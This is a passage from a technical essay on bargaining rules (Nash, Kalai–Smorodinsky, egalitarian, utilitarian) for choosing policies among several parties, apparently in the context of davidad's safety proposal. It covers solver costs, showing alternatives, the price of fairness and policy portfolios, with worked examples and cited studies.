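| New value for a policy outside the lottery | Nash | None |
| New units for one party | Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky | None |
| A different party weight | Utilitarian | 1 per weight |
| New value for a party's favourite policy | Kalai–Smorodinsky | 1 for its best case, then a rerun |
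| Larger change in one disagreement utility or report | All except utilitarian | 1 rerun |
| Each party splitting in turn | Nash | n reruns |
| Each policy in the lottery failing in turn | All | Up to n reruns |

With ten parties and a tolerance of 0.05, a full run of the egalitarian method takes at most 460 calls. Testing a large change in each party's disagreement utility, scale and reports, one at a time, would take 30 reruns, or at most 13,800 calls. A grid of party weights in steps of one tenth takes 92,378 calls.

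## What the parties cannot see when only one policy is computed

The checks in the previous section show how the chosen policy would respond to a change, but not which other policies the parties could have had. That matters if the parties have to approve the result. In one experiment, people judged a plan much more accurately when they also saw one to three alternatives to it. But ten parties couldn't read a complete frontier, and even a few alternatives can make it easier to misreport utilities and harder to keep an agreement.

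### Alternatives to the Nash outcome

Suppose the planner applies the Nash rule to the running example and reports only the outcome. The table compares that outcome with three other lotteries the parties could have had.

| Lottery | A | B | C | Product of gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash: 89% d, 11% c | 4.44 | 2.67 | 1.33 | 15.80 |
| 100% d | 5 | 3 | 1 | 15.00 |
| 80% d, 20% c | 4 | 2.4 | 1.6 | 15.36 |
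| 56% d, 25% a, 19% c | 5.78 | 1.67 | 1.33 | 12.84 |

The products for policy d alone and the 80–20 lottery are 5% and 3% below the Nash outcome's, which is probably less than the error in most estimates of what people want. But party C gets 1 from policy d and 1.6 from the 80–20 lottery. If C sees only the Nash outcome, it can't tell how much it stands to gain or lose from such a small difference in the product.

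The parties also can't see who loses when others gain. In the last row, A gets 30% more than under Nash and only B loses, since C's utility stays the same. With policy d, A and B both gain and C loses. Anyone defending the Nash outcome to A and B would need this comparison too, because it shows how C benefits from their concession.

The rule itself is harder to challenge when the parties can't see what other rules would produce. C would get 2.14 under the egalitarian rule, 61% more than under Nash, so it has a reason to ask why they are using Nash. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* that choosing an AI system's objective can involve moral trade-offs, for example between safety, fairness and cost. They want the public to decide how much weight each group of stakeholders gets, perhaps through a council advised by experts, so that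 technical arguments can't override public input. A council that had seen the result of only one rule would choose those weights without knowing how they change the outcome.

### Voting on a proposal and the status quo

When the stakeholders in davidad's proposal review the bargaining solver's choice, they receive reports on the proposed policy and on the "status-quo trajectory", which is where the world is heading without that policy. They then decide by a weighted majority vote, or by another procedure that a weighted majority prefers.

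Suppose the status quo gives everyone zero. Party B learns that it would get 2.67 from the policy, so it votes yes. A and C do the same. But all three would also vote for the egalitarian outcome, the Kalai–Smorodinsky outcome or policy d. They would even vote for a coin toss between the Nash lottery and doing nothing, which wastes half of everyone's gain. The vote tests only whether a proposal is better than the status quo. To rule out waste, the voters have to rely on the solver's proof that its policy is optimal.

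If B knows that the solver used the Nash rule, it can also infer that its best case is between 2.67 and 8. B could therefore be getting anywhere from a third of its best case to all of it. The true figure is 44%. Under the egalitarian rule, B can't infer an upper limit on its best case from the two reports unless the planner also publishes the party weights.

The status-quo report is also a forecast. If it's too pessimistic, voters might approve a poor policy, and they'd have no other proposal to compare it with. Davidad asks for "decision-relevant reports", which could include alternatives, but he mentions only the proposed policy and the status quo.

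### Why people may need to see options first

Roijers and colleagues illustrate why it's hard to set weights in advance with a new train line that would make a city's transport more efficient but block a beautiful view. Economists could estimate the value of the view from house prices, but the people deciding may find it unnatural to express their preferences that way. Weighing hypothetical trade-offs can be much harder than choosing between actual alternatives, especially for a committee or legislature whose members disagree. Decision analysts therefore usually present the alternatives before they ask about preferences.

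*What Lies beyond the Pareto Front?* (Osika, Zatarain Salazar and colleagues, 2023) surveys methods for helping people choose among efficient solutions. It cites psychological research suggesting that people often work out their preferences when they choose, and that those preferences depend on the context. One example is the dispute over Ethiopia's dam on the Nile. A solution there specifies how much water to release from four reservoirs in Ethiopia, Sudan and Egypt each month for 20 years, which makes 960 decisions. An Egyptian negotiator might find it hard to say how much Ethiopian electricity would justify a given water shortage, but could probably say which of two release plans was worse.

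Osika and colleagues also argue that a single solution is less informative than a set, because decision-makers typically learn only its combined score. This is less of a problem for a bargaining solver, which calculates each party's utility, but those utilities still don't show what other outcomes were possible.

Even people who are willing to set weights may not know what effect the weights will have. *ParetoChat* (Ceyhan, 2026) makes this point about delivery companies, which balance goals such as cost and service quality. The effect of a weight depends on the units of each goal and on which trade-offs are available, so people can adjust the weights over many resource-intensive runs and still not get what they want.

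### Experiments with alternatives

In the most relevant experiment, Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan (2020, *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning*) asked people to judge routes for a robot delivering a package in a building. The robot's planner combined three objectives: travel time, collisions, and intrusion into private areas. Participants received a list of costs, such as $1 per second of travel, and had to decide whether the robot's route was the best one available at those costs. The route was the best one in half of the scenarios, and in the rest the robot had used different weights.

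All participants saw the route on a map, with its expected time, collisions and intrusiveness. Half of them also saw one to three efficient alternatives. For each objective that could be improved, the planner looked for a route that improved it and showed how much worse that route was on the other objectives. For example, it might have rejected a route five minutes shorter because the expected number of collisions was 0.4 higher.

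Sukkerd and colleagues recruited 106 people online and excluded seven who failed comprehension checks. The remaining 99 each judged three routes. Seeing the alternatives multiplied their odds of a correct answer by 3.8 (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 7.1) and raised their confidence by 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 4.

Odds can make an effect look larger than it is, so the next table converts the paper's regression results into the chance that a typical participant was right.

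| | Robot's route was best | A better route existed |
|---|---|---|
| Without alternatives | 68% | 44% |
| With alternatives | 89% | 75% |

The 44% is the most worrying figure. People who saw no alternatives were wrong more often than right about routes that didn't suit their preferences, yet they were about as confident as they were about routes that did. They had roughly the information that a report on a proposed policy would contain.

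The task was easier than a real review in one way, because participants knew exactly how much each objective mattered and could find a better route by adding up the costs of the routes on the screen. They were also judging for one person, while a party to a bargain has to decide whether a compromise is acceptable. The experiment is good evidence that people overlook better options they haven't seen, but weaker evidence about whether seeing them would lead to better agreements.

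*How Should Planning Agents ReSHAPE Their Search Space?* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examines people who don't know their own trade-offs and whose requests rule out plans they would like. A traveller might ask for restaurants rated at least 3.8, but accept a lower rating if the meals were much cheaper. Twenty people each judged six trips on behalf of a described traveller. In every case where the plan outside the request offered a trade-off that suited the traveller, a majority chose it. When it offered compensation the traveller didn't care about, most people kept to the request.

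Zhang and colleagues then tested AI agents on 88 travel problems with simulated users. Each agent could use up to ten units of feedback before passing a revised request to a planner. With the same model, asking about preferences led to an acceptable plan 22% of the time, and showing plans outside the request one at a time led to one 35% of the time, compared with 12% for the original request. Showing plans also improved the revised requests by 9.7 points on a 100-point scale that rewards including acceptable plans and excluding unacceptable ones.

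One reaction to one plan doubled the success rate, which stopped rising after about four units of feedback. But the simulated users had fixed preferences and judged every plan perfectly. Real people might change their minds as they go, and several parties might react to the same plan in opposite ways.

Ceyhan also tested a chatbot that turns requests in ordinary language into settings for an optimizer, using a simulated decision-maker whose preferences followed a hidden formula. The chatbot needed to generate fewer solutions than established interactive methods, but the quality of its final choice was less consistent, though more rounds of conversation improved it. On real courier assignments, the chatbot sometimes translated a preference into the wrong settings, so users need to see those settings and be able to correct them.

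If the planner instead waits for the parties to ask about alternatives, they may not know what to ask. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that answers questions such as why a plan leaves out a certain goal. In a pilot study, people without technical training often struggled to think of questions and used the explanations less than intended, so the researchers had the system suggest questions. In a bargain, the choice of suggestions would affect which alternatives the parties noticed.

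### Too many policies to read

The simplest objection to showing the frontier is that nobody could take it in. In the earlier ten-party example, spending ten seconds on each of the 431,910 possible corners would take 50 days without a break, not counting the lotteries between them.

Even much smaller problems are difficult. Osika and colleagues report that five objectives can produce hundreds of solutions, and that even three or four objectives can be overwhelming. They also cite a study that found a limit on how many dimensions a person can consider at once. Charts don't solve this. One common method plots every pair of objectives, which takes three charts for three objectives and 45 for ten. Another draws each solution as a line across parallel axes, which quickly becomes cluttered. Most of the tools are for engineers and researchers, although the people deciding might be members of a city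 council.

This argues strongly against showing everything, but not against showing three alternatives. Sukkerd and colleagues showed at most three in their experiment, and doing so made a large difference. Their method looks for one alternative per objective, so ten parties would need at most ten extra searches. Each search adds a constraint and may take longer than an ordinary solver call, particularly if the planner allows only deterministic policies, as theirs does.

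Someone still has to decide which alternatives to show, and could influence the parties by leaving some out. Requiring the planner to find one alternative that improves each party's outcome by a stated amount leaves less room for this. Another option is a portfolio, a small set of policies computed to suit many different rules. Researchers don't yet know much about what would help most. Osika and colleagues found few systematic studies of who the decision-makers are or what support they need, and say that much of the work relies on researchers' own assumptions.

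### Choosing from the frontier still takes a rule

One person can look at the Pareto frontier and pick a favourite policy, but several parties need a procedure for choosing. Any procedure that always produces a choice is a rule, so the parties still need a rule even if they can see the whole frontier.

But the parties could still use what they see to choose the rule. *Beyond Predictions* (Vineis, Perelli and Tolomei, 2025) takes this approach to decisions that affect several stakeholders. Its system tests several compromise rules on past data, scores the results on measures the users have chosen, and recommends the rule with the best overall score. In two real-world case studies, it did better on several measures than systems that only predict outcomes.

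The system still needs a rule for combining the measures, so the parties could end up disagreeing about that rule instead. It also puts everyone's rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, which Vineis and colleagues say makes them comparable. That choice of scale affects the result of any rule that adds utilities.

Parties who see the results before choosing a rule may also support whichever rule favours them. In the running example, A does best under the utilitarian rule, B under Nash and C under the egalitarian rule. That doesn't necessarily lead to deadlock. If the three vote on the four outcomes two at a time, Kalai–Smorodinsky beats each of the others by two votes to one, because it is every party's second choice. The result is fragile, though, since A prefers Kalai–Smorodinsky to Nash by only 0.06.

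### When alternatives reopen the bargain

Adding more alternatives can make a majority vote unstable. Suppose the parties may propose any lottery as a replacement for the Nash outcome. A and B both prefer policy d, so they can outvote C and take away the extra utility that the Nash rule gave it. Policy d isn't safe either:

- A and C prefer a coin toss between policies a and c, which gives (6, 0, 2), to policy d.
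- B and C prefer a lottery with 40% on b and 60% on c, which gives (0, 2.4, 2.4), to that coin toss.
- A and B prefer policy d, which gives (5, 3, 1), to the lottery over b and c.

The voting can cycle like this forever. Davidad's review step avoids the problem as long as the parties decide only whether to deploy one proposal. If the reports also showed the alternatives, A and B might reject the Nash outcome, hoping to get d next. The parties could prevent this by agreeing beforehand that alternatives are for information only, or that replacing the proposal requires everyone's consent. Under the second rule, no party could lose its share to a majority, but any party could block a change.

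Seeing the alternatives can also help a party lie. Under the Nash rule, party A gains by understating the value of policy d, which is worth 5 to it. If A reports 3.1, the solver compensates by giving A more of policy a, and A's true utility rises from 4.44 to 5.29. But if A reports 2.9, the solver stops using d and A gets only 4. The threshold is 3 because d gives B half of its best case and C a quarter, so d is worth using only if A reports at least the remaining quarter of its own best case, which is 12. A can calculate this threshold only if it knows what the policies are worth to B and C, so a large lie is risky without that information.

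The planner can avoid helping liars by collecting everyone's final reports before showing the alternatives, but this removes much of the benefit for people who need to see options to find out what they want. They could still use the alternatives to judge the result, but not to correct their reports. Vineis and colleagues assume that everyone reports honestly and leave strategic behaviour to future work. That assumption is reasonable if the reports come from, say, careful interviews with patients, but probably not if they come from competing companies.

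Hiding the alternatives doesn't guarantee a lasting agreement either. People in the robot experiment who hadn't seen better routes were confident and often wrong. Parties who accept a policy because they haven't seen better ones may want to reopen the agreement when they do, and the policy could already be in use by then.

### The price of fairness

A planner can disclose something about the alternatives without showing any of them. The price of fairness is the share of the largest possible total utility that the parties give up by using a fair rule:

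price = (utilitarian total − fair total) / utilitarian total.

In the running example, the utilitarian solution has a total utility of 12. The total is 30% lower under the Nash rule, 31% lower under Kalai–Smorodinsky and 46% lower under the egalitarian rule. Calculating these losses takes one extra solver call, to find the utilitarian solution.

The operations researchers Dimitris Bertsimas, Vivek Farias and Nikolaos Trichakis introduced the term in 2011 and worked out how high the price can be. They assumed that the feasible set is convex, as it is when lotteries are available, and that disagreement gives everyone zero. If all n parties also have the same best case, the price is at most

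- 1 − (2√n − 1)/n for the Nash rule, and
- 1 − 4n/(n + 1)² for Kalai–Smorodinsky, which they call max-min fairness and use in its leximin version.

| Parties | Nash, at most | Kalai–Smorodinsky, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.6% | 11.1% |
| 3 | 17.9% | 25% |
| 10 | 46.8% | 66.9% |
| 100 | 81% | 96.1% |

For every number of parties, some bargaining problem reaches the Kalai–Smorodinsky bound. Cao, Ding and Granot (2023) explain in *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* that the Nash bound can be reached only when the number of parties is a square number. They prove that the maximum loss for two parties is 6.7%, not 8.6%. One example that reaches this maximum has two policies, worth (1, 0.27) and (0, 1) to the two parties. The utilitarian rule picks the first, for a total of 1.27. The Nash rule picks a lottery that gives (0.68, 0.50), for a total of 1.18.

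The Nash price of 30% in the running example is well above the 17.9% limit for three parties because that limit assumes equal best cases, and the best cases here are 12, 6 and 4. Rescaling each party's utilities so that its best case is 1 leaves the Nash policy unchanged, but the utilitarian rule then picks policy d and the Nash price falls to 1.6%. If a planner reports a price without explaining its units, the parties can't tell which scale the planner used.

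Cao and colleagues say that rescaling is fine when the utilities only represent each party's preferences, but not when they measure something in a common unit, such as money, flight delays or the years of healthy life that patients gain from a kidney transplant. For those cases, they derive exact bounds on the share of the possible total that is lost, given any set of best cases. This share can be highest when one party has a very large best case and the others have very small ones. Suppose ten parties share a machine that is worth 1,000 to one of them and 1 to each of the others. Both rules give everyone a tenth of the time, so the total is about 101 out of a possible 1,000, and 90% is lost.

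A single figure for the loss in total utility also doesn't show which parties lose. In the running example, the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions have almost the same total loss, even though B does noticeably worse under Kalai–Smorodinsky. The Nash solution's total is 30% lower than the utilitarian solution's, but only A loses. A gets 7.56 less, while B gains 2.67 and C gains 1.33.

The price is also calculated by the utilitarian standard for every rule, so no rule can look better than the utilitarian one. The planner could also publish how far each rule's lowest gain falls below the egalitarian level. That shortfall is 30% for Kalai–Smorodinsky, 38% for Nash and 100% for the utilitarian rule.

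## Computing a few policies instead of one or all

A planner has options between computing one policy and computing the whole frontier. It can compute a portfolio, a small set of policies that contains a near-optimal one for every rule in some family. It can also answer questions about particular alternatives, let the parties steer the search, or attach a fixed set of comparison points to its proposal. For ten parties, these designs take from a couple of extra solver calls to about 40,000, while the coarse grid of party weights takes 92,378.

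### A family of rules with one setting

The egalitarian, Nash and utilitarian rules belong to the same family. If gᵢ is party i's gain over disagreement, the p-mean of the gains is

[(g₁^p + g₂^p + … + gₙ^p) / n]^(1/p),

and each value of p up to 1 gives a rule that picks the policy with the largest p-mean. At p = 1 the p-mean is the ordinary average, so the rule is utilitarian. As p approaches 0 it becomes the nth root of the product, which is the Nash rule. As p falls towards −∞ it approaches the smallest gain, which is the egalitarian rule.

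Lower values of p give more weight to parties with smaller gains. Suppose one party's gain is half of another's. An extra point for that party counts the same as a point for the other at p = 1, twice as much at p = 0, four times as much at p = −1 and 64 times as much at p = −5. The table shows the effect in the running example.

| p | Utilities of A, B, C | Largest p-mean |
|---|---|---|
| −∞ (egalitarian) | (2.14, 2.14, 2.14) | 2.14 |
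| −1 | (3.72, 2.23, 1.77) | 2.34 |
| 0 (Nash) | (4.44, 2.67, 1.33) | 2.51 |
| 0.5 | (5.81, 2.65, 0.88) | 2.76 |
| 0.8 | (10.07, 0.83, 0.28) | 3.18 |
| 1 (utilitarian) | (12, 0, 0) | 4.00 |

When parties disagree about whether p should be −1 or 0, the choice changes each party's utility by less than one point. Raising p from 0.5 to 1, however, doubles party A's utility and leaves the other two with none.

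### When to add a policy

Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, compute a portfolio for the whole range of p. The parties first choose α, the fraction of the best possible p-mean that they want guaranteed. The method then works upwards:

1. Start at p₀ = −ln(n) / ln(1/α) and find the best policy there. At such a low p, the p-mean is at most 1/α times the smallest gain, so this policy is also good enough for every lower p.
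2. Look for a higher p up to which the latest policy is still good enough, by repeatedly halving the range between the current p and 1.
3. If the search reaches 1, stop. Otherwise find the best policy at the new p, add it to the portfolio and go back to step 2.

Step 2 only has to compare the two ends of the range, because the p-mean of a fixed set of gains never falls as p rises. If the policy's p-mean at the bottom of the range is at least α times the best p-mean at the top, then at every p in between, the policy's p-mean is also at least α times the best possible.

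With α = 0.8, the running example starts at p₀ = −4.92, where the best lottery gives (2.66, 2.17, 2.02). The search then tries p = −1.96, −0.48 and 0.26. At p = −0.48, the first lottery has a p-mean of 2.26, which is 87% of the best p-mean at p = 0.26, so it's good enough up to p = 0.26. The best lottery at p = 0.26 gives (4.91, 2.95, 1.05) and is good enough up to p = 0.81. The best lottery at p = 0.81 gives (10.41, 0.68, 0.23) and is good enough up to p = 1.

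The method is conservative, since the starting lottery would stay above 80% until p was past 0.5. The three lotteries therefore do better than guaranteed, and for every p at least one of them is within 7% of the best. A portfolio of the egalitarian, Nash and utilitarian solutions would do nearly as well here, coming within about 10%, but this isn't guaranteed in other problems.

A policy with a good p-mean doesn't necessarily give each party what the exact rule would. At p = 0, the lottery worth (4.91, 2.95, 1.05) has a p-mean within 1.2% of the Nash solution's, but party C gets 21% less from it than from the Nash solution.

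### How the portfolio grows

Kim and colleagues assume that every reward is positive and let κ be the largest possible reward divided by the smallest. They prove that the size of the portfolio is at most of order

ln κ / ln(1/α).

The bound on the portfolio's size doesn't depend on the number of parties, because the best p-mean rises by a factor of at least 1/√α from one policy to the next, except perhaps at the last step, and by at most a factor of κ over the whole range of p. That leaves room for only about 2 ln κ / ln(1/α) steps, or about 44 policies when κ = 10 and α = 0.9. The experiments needed far fewer.

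Kim and colleagues count finding the best policy at one value of p as a single call. "Optimization" is a better name, because a planner that handles only weighted sums has to reweight the parties and run many times to find that policy, as it does for the Nash solution. The number of optimizations is at most of order (ln κ)² · ln ln n / ln(1/α), ignoring smaller factors. The number of parties matters only because having more of them lowers p₀, which gives step 2 a longer range to halve. Going from ten parties to a million makes the range at most six times as long, so step 2 needs at most three more halvings each time it runs.

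The egalitarian method takes at most 460 solver calls for ten parties at a tolerance of 0.05. If each of 43 optimizations took that many, the total would be about 20,000. The planner can reduce this by starting each optimization from the previous policy. Kim and colleagues prove that the best policy for one value of p is nearly the best for a nearby value.

### Three experiments

In the first experiment, an aid agency divides limited resources among 12 clusters of neighbourhoods after a natural disaster. The second uses data from ARMMAN, an Indian non-profit that sends health advice to mothers by automated voice message. Its health workers can also phone a limited number of the 2,100 women in the sample each week. The reward functions favour different social groups. In the third, a simulated taxi divides its time among four routes.

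The table shows the lowest fraction of the best p-mean that each portfolio reached at any p tested. The last column is for a method that needs less computation, running only one optimization per policy. It starts with a low p and p = 1, then keeps adding the midpoint of whichever interval seems worst covered.

| Task | Policies | Optimizations | Lowest fraction | Cheaper method, same number of policies |
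|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disaster aid | 2 | 9 | 0.904 | 0.921 |
| Disaster aid | 4 | 43 | 0.998 | 0.921 |
| Maternal health | 2 | 7 | 0.982 | 0.938 |
| Maternal health | 7 | 69 | 1.000 | 0.990 |
| Taxi | 3 | 44 | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| Taxi | 10 | 144 | 0.99 | 0.92 |

In the disaster task, the method that uses less computation did better with two optimizations than the main method did with nine. But it then stayed at 0.921 even with five policies, and it has no guarantee. Choosing values of p at random did worse than the main method in that task, reaching 0.888 with four policies, and choosing four policies at random reached only 0.609.

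These results are good evidence that a few policies can cover the whole family. They're weaker evidence about computing time, because the planner chose from a list of existing policies (10,000 in the disaster task and 200 in the health task). Each optimization only required scoring the policies on the list, which is much easier than searching a full MDP. The fractions also compare each portfolio with the best policy on the list, and a better one might exist outside it.

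A portfolio can fall short of α when the planner is imperfect. The taxi task used Fan and colleagues' learning method, which doesn't always find the best policy. A portfolio of eight policies reached only 0.87 when α was 0.9, although a portfolio of three had reached 0.97. The bound on the portfolio's size also doesn't apply to this task, because κ isn't defined when the taxi gets zero for moving and −10 for trying to pick up or drop off a passenger in the wrong place.

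The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule isn't in the family, so the portfolio's guarantee doesn't cover it. In the running example, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives every party 37.5% of its best case, while the best of the three lotteries by that standard gives party C only 26%. The planner could first divide each party's gains by its best case, which would take n solver calls. The p = −∞ end of the family would then be the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, but the family would no longer include the original egalitarian rule.

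### When the rules agree and when they don't

Sometimes one policy is best under many rules. *Optimizing for Fairness in Generalized Kidney Exchange* (2026) studies lotteries over exchanges in which patients swap willing but incompatible donors. It proves that if each extra patient adds less to the number of possible transplants as the group gets larger, the leximin lottery is also best under the Nash rule and several other fairness measures.

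In other cases the rules give different results. Suppose a swap between two patients and a swap among three have one patient in common, so only one swap can go ahead. The utilitarian rule always picks the three-way swap, which gives 3 transplants. The leximin rule picks each swap half the time, for an average of 2.5 transplants, and the Nash rule picks the three-way swap two-thirds of the time, for an average of 2.67.

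Gupta, Moondra and Singh (2023), in *Balancing Notions of Equity*, show that a single policy can do badly when it has to serve many rules. When identical jobs are divided among n workers with different speeds, any single division can be worse than the best one under some rule by a factor that grows as √n. A portfolio whose size grows with the logarithm of n contains a division within a factor of slightly more than four of the best for every rule that gives fixed weights to the heaviest workload, the next heaviest and so on. For more complicated problems, the number of policies needed to cover these rules can grow almost as fast as a power of n.

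The hardest family to cover is the one with every possible set of party weights. *Provably Small Portfolios for Multiobjective Optimization with Application to Subsidized Facility Location* (Gupta, Moondra and Singh, 2025) gives an example in which the parties have costs to minimize and every possible group of parties has its own policy. Each policy gives the parties in its group a moderate cost, which rises steeply with the group's size, and gives everyone else an enormous cost. If only one group's parties have any weight, no other group's policy comes within a factor of two of the best. To stay within that factor for every set of weights, the portfolio needs 2ⁿ − 1 policies for n parties, or 1,023 for ten parties and more than a million for 20.

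Families of rules with a single setting are much easier. The same paper proves that if a family moves steadily from the total cost to the largest cost, about ln(n)/ε policies are enough to come within a fraction ε of the best. The largest cost is always at least 1/n of the total, so the best value can drop by a factor of 1 + ε only a limited number of times.

Gupta and colleagues used this method to choose sites for ten new pharmacies in Mississippi, in addition to 206 existing ones. They divided the population into 16 groups by congressional district, poverty and whether people lived in a town. With ε = 0.15 and a subsidy of at most 2% of revenue, four plans covered the family. Each removed between 43 and 51 of the state's 348 "medical deserts", poor areas far from a large chain pharmacy.

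The totals are similar, but the plans help different people. The plan with the lowest total distance cuts the average trip for poor rural areas by 14% in District 4 and 12% in District 2. The plan with the lowest maximum cuts it by 0.6% in District 4 and 19% in District 2. A legislator from either district would learn more from these four plans than from a description of the rules. However, Gupta and colleagues leave open whether the choice of groups affects which plans appear.

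### Answering questions on request

A portfolio shows how the outcome depends on the rule. A party may have a narrower question, such as whether it could get more if the others gave up a little. The planner can answer this by maximizing that party's utility while keeping the others above stated minimums.

Suppose party C asks for the most it could get if A kept at least 4 and B at least 2. The planner has already computed the Nash solution, a lottery over policies c and d. The best mixture of those two that meets C's conditions gives C 1.6. A solver call with weights of 0.6, 0 and 1 on A, B and C then finds policy a, which scores 7.2, while c and d each score 4. After the planner adds policy a, the best mixture gives the three parties 4, 2 and 1.78, and a second solver call confirms that no other mixture meeting the conditions gives C more.

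For each party, the planner could also work out how much that party could get if each of the others gave up at most 10%.

| Who gains | Utilities of A, B, C | Increase over Nash |
|---|---|---|
| Party A | (5.2, 2.4, 1.2) | 17% |
| Party B | (4, 3, 1.2) | 12.5% |
| Party C | (4, 2.4, 1.6) | 20% |

The Nash weights put a limit on every alternative, which gives a rough answer without any further search, since it means nobody can gain more than 20% in this way. The exact answers show that C can reach that limit and B can't. Finding them takes one search per party, so ten parties need ten searches. If each search needed as many calls as the egalitarian solution, the total would be 4,600, but a planner that reuses its earlier policies may need only a few calls per search.

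Ceyhan's chatbot can answer such questions. In one example, a user asks for a balance between cost and delivery time and gets a plan that costs €9,000 with an average delivery time of 36 minutes. The user then asks for about 30 minutes, and the chatbot finds a plan with 34 minutes for €25,000. The user says that's too much, asks for something in between, and gets a plan with 35 minutes for €14,000. Each request takes one optimization, or up to three if the optimizer keeps returning plans the user has already seen.

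Requests for something "in between" put both upper and lower limits on each objective, and Ceyhan warns that the result may then be inefficient. A plan outside the limits could be better on one objective and no worse on the other. A planner for several parties should check for such a plan before showing them an answer.

Parties can see the trade-offs around the chosen policy only where someone asks about them. Answering these questions may not require new data, since Wang's result implies that one dataset can serve every later choice of party weights.

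### Steering from one point to the next

Parties who don't yet know what they want may need a longer search, in which they state their preferences while the planner works and change them as they learn which trade-offs are possible. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) describes these interactive methods as an alternative to fixing preferences before the planner starts or choosing from a complete set of policies afterwards.

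*Interactive Nonlinear Multiobjective Optimization Methods* (Miettinen, Hakanen and Podkopaev, 2016) describes the usual steps of an interactive method. The planner shows the user the best and worst values to expect for each objective, then a neutral compromise. The user says what should change, perhaps by setting a target for each objective or by marking which ones may get worse. The planner computes one or more new solutions, the user picks a favourite, and they repeat this until the user is satisfied. The planner computes solutions only in the part of the frontier that interests the user.

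The number of solutions per round depends on the method. In the software that Ceyhan used for comparison, a method based on targets returns up to n + 1 solutions per round, and NIMBUS, in which the user classifies the objectives, returns up to four. Minimizing the largest shortfall from a set of targets is the egalitarian problem with the targets in place of the disagreement point. If every solution takes 460 solver calls, eight rounds for ten parties take up to about 40,500 calls with targets and 14,700 with NIMBUS, including ten initial calls to find the best cases.

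*Adaptive Alignment* (2024) proposes steering among policies that the planner has already learned. After each piece of feedback, the system moves to the next closest policy on the frontier in the direction the user wants. The gradual changes may seem more stable to users, but large changes take longer. A portfolio would suit this steering, because the parties could move up or down the range of p without waiting for the planner to learn a new policy.

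Miettinen and colleagues assume a single decision-maker, which is the main obstacle to using these methods for a bargain. The 2019 survey *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* described negotiating during planning or learning as unexplored. If a majority chooses each step, the search can cycle, as in the voting example.

The NAUTILUS method, which Ceyhan also describes, avoids this by starting from a poor outcome and moving towards the frontier. A bargain naturally starts from disagreement, so every step can benefit everyone. Suppose the first step in the running example takes the parties from (0, 0, 0) to (2, 1.5, 1). If none of them gives up what it has gained, the most each can still reach falls from (12, 6, 4) to (7, 3.9, 2.6). The parties see these maximums fall while they still have time to object.

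Someone still has to choose the direction of each step, and that choice determines the result. Giving every party the same number of points at each step leads to the egalitarian solution, while giving each party the same share of its best case leads to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. If the parties negotiate each step separately, they don't need to agree on a rule in advance, but the outcome may depend on who negotiates more patiently.

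### A fixed package of comparisons

In the simplest design, which needs no conversation, the planner computes the policy that the agreed rule selects and publishes it with each party's best case and the outcomes under the rival rules. Benac and colleagues do something similar in their negotiation benchmark, where they compute the utilitarian and Nash outcomes and compare the players' agreements against them.

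The next table shows what this adds for ten parties who have chosen the Nash rule, at a tolerance of 0.05.

| Comparison | Extra solver calls | What a party can see |
|---|---|---|
| Each party's best case | 10 | What share of its best case it would get |
| Utilitarian solution | 1 | How much total utility the parties give up |
| Egalitarian solution | Up to 460 | How much the worst-off party could have |
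| Kalai–Smorodinsky solution | Up to 460 | What it would get if all shares were equal |

The total is at most 931 solver calls, about 1% of what the coarse grid needs. If the model is small enough to write out, 13 linear programs are enough. The planner can also show who would be worse off under each party's favourite policy by evaluating it for all the others, which needs no further solver calls.

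In the running example, party C would see what the egalitarian rule would give it, so it could challenge the choice of rule. The package doesn't show C the nearby lottery that would give it 1.6, so it would be useful to add the standard question for each party. Together they would take at most 5,531 extra calls for ten parties.

The comparison policies don't need safety proofs if nobody intends to use them. But without proofs, a party's best case might come from a policy that would fail verification, and the party would then feel cheated of an outcome that was never available. The planner should at least label which comparison policies have passed verification.
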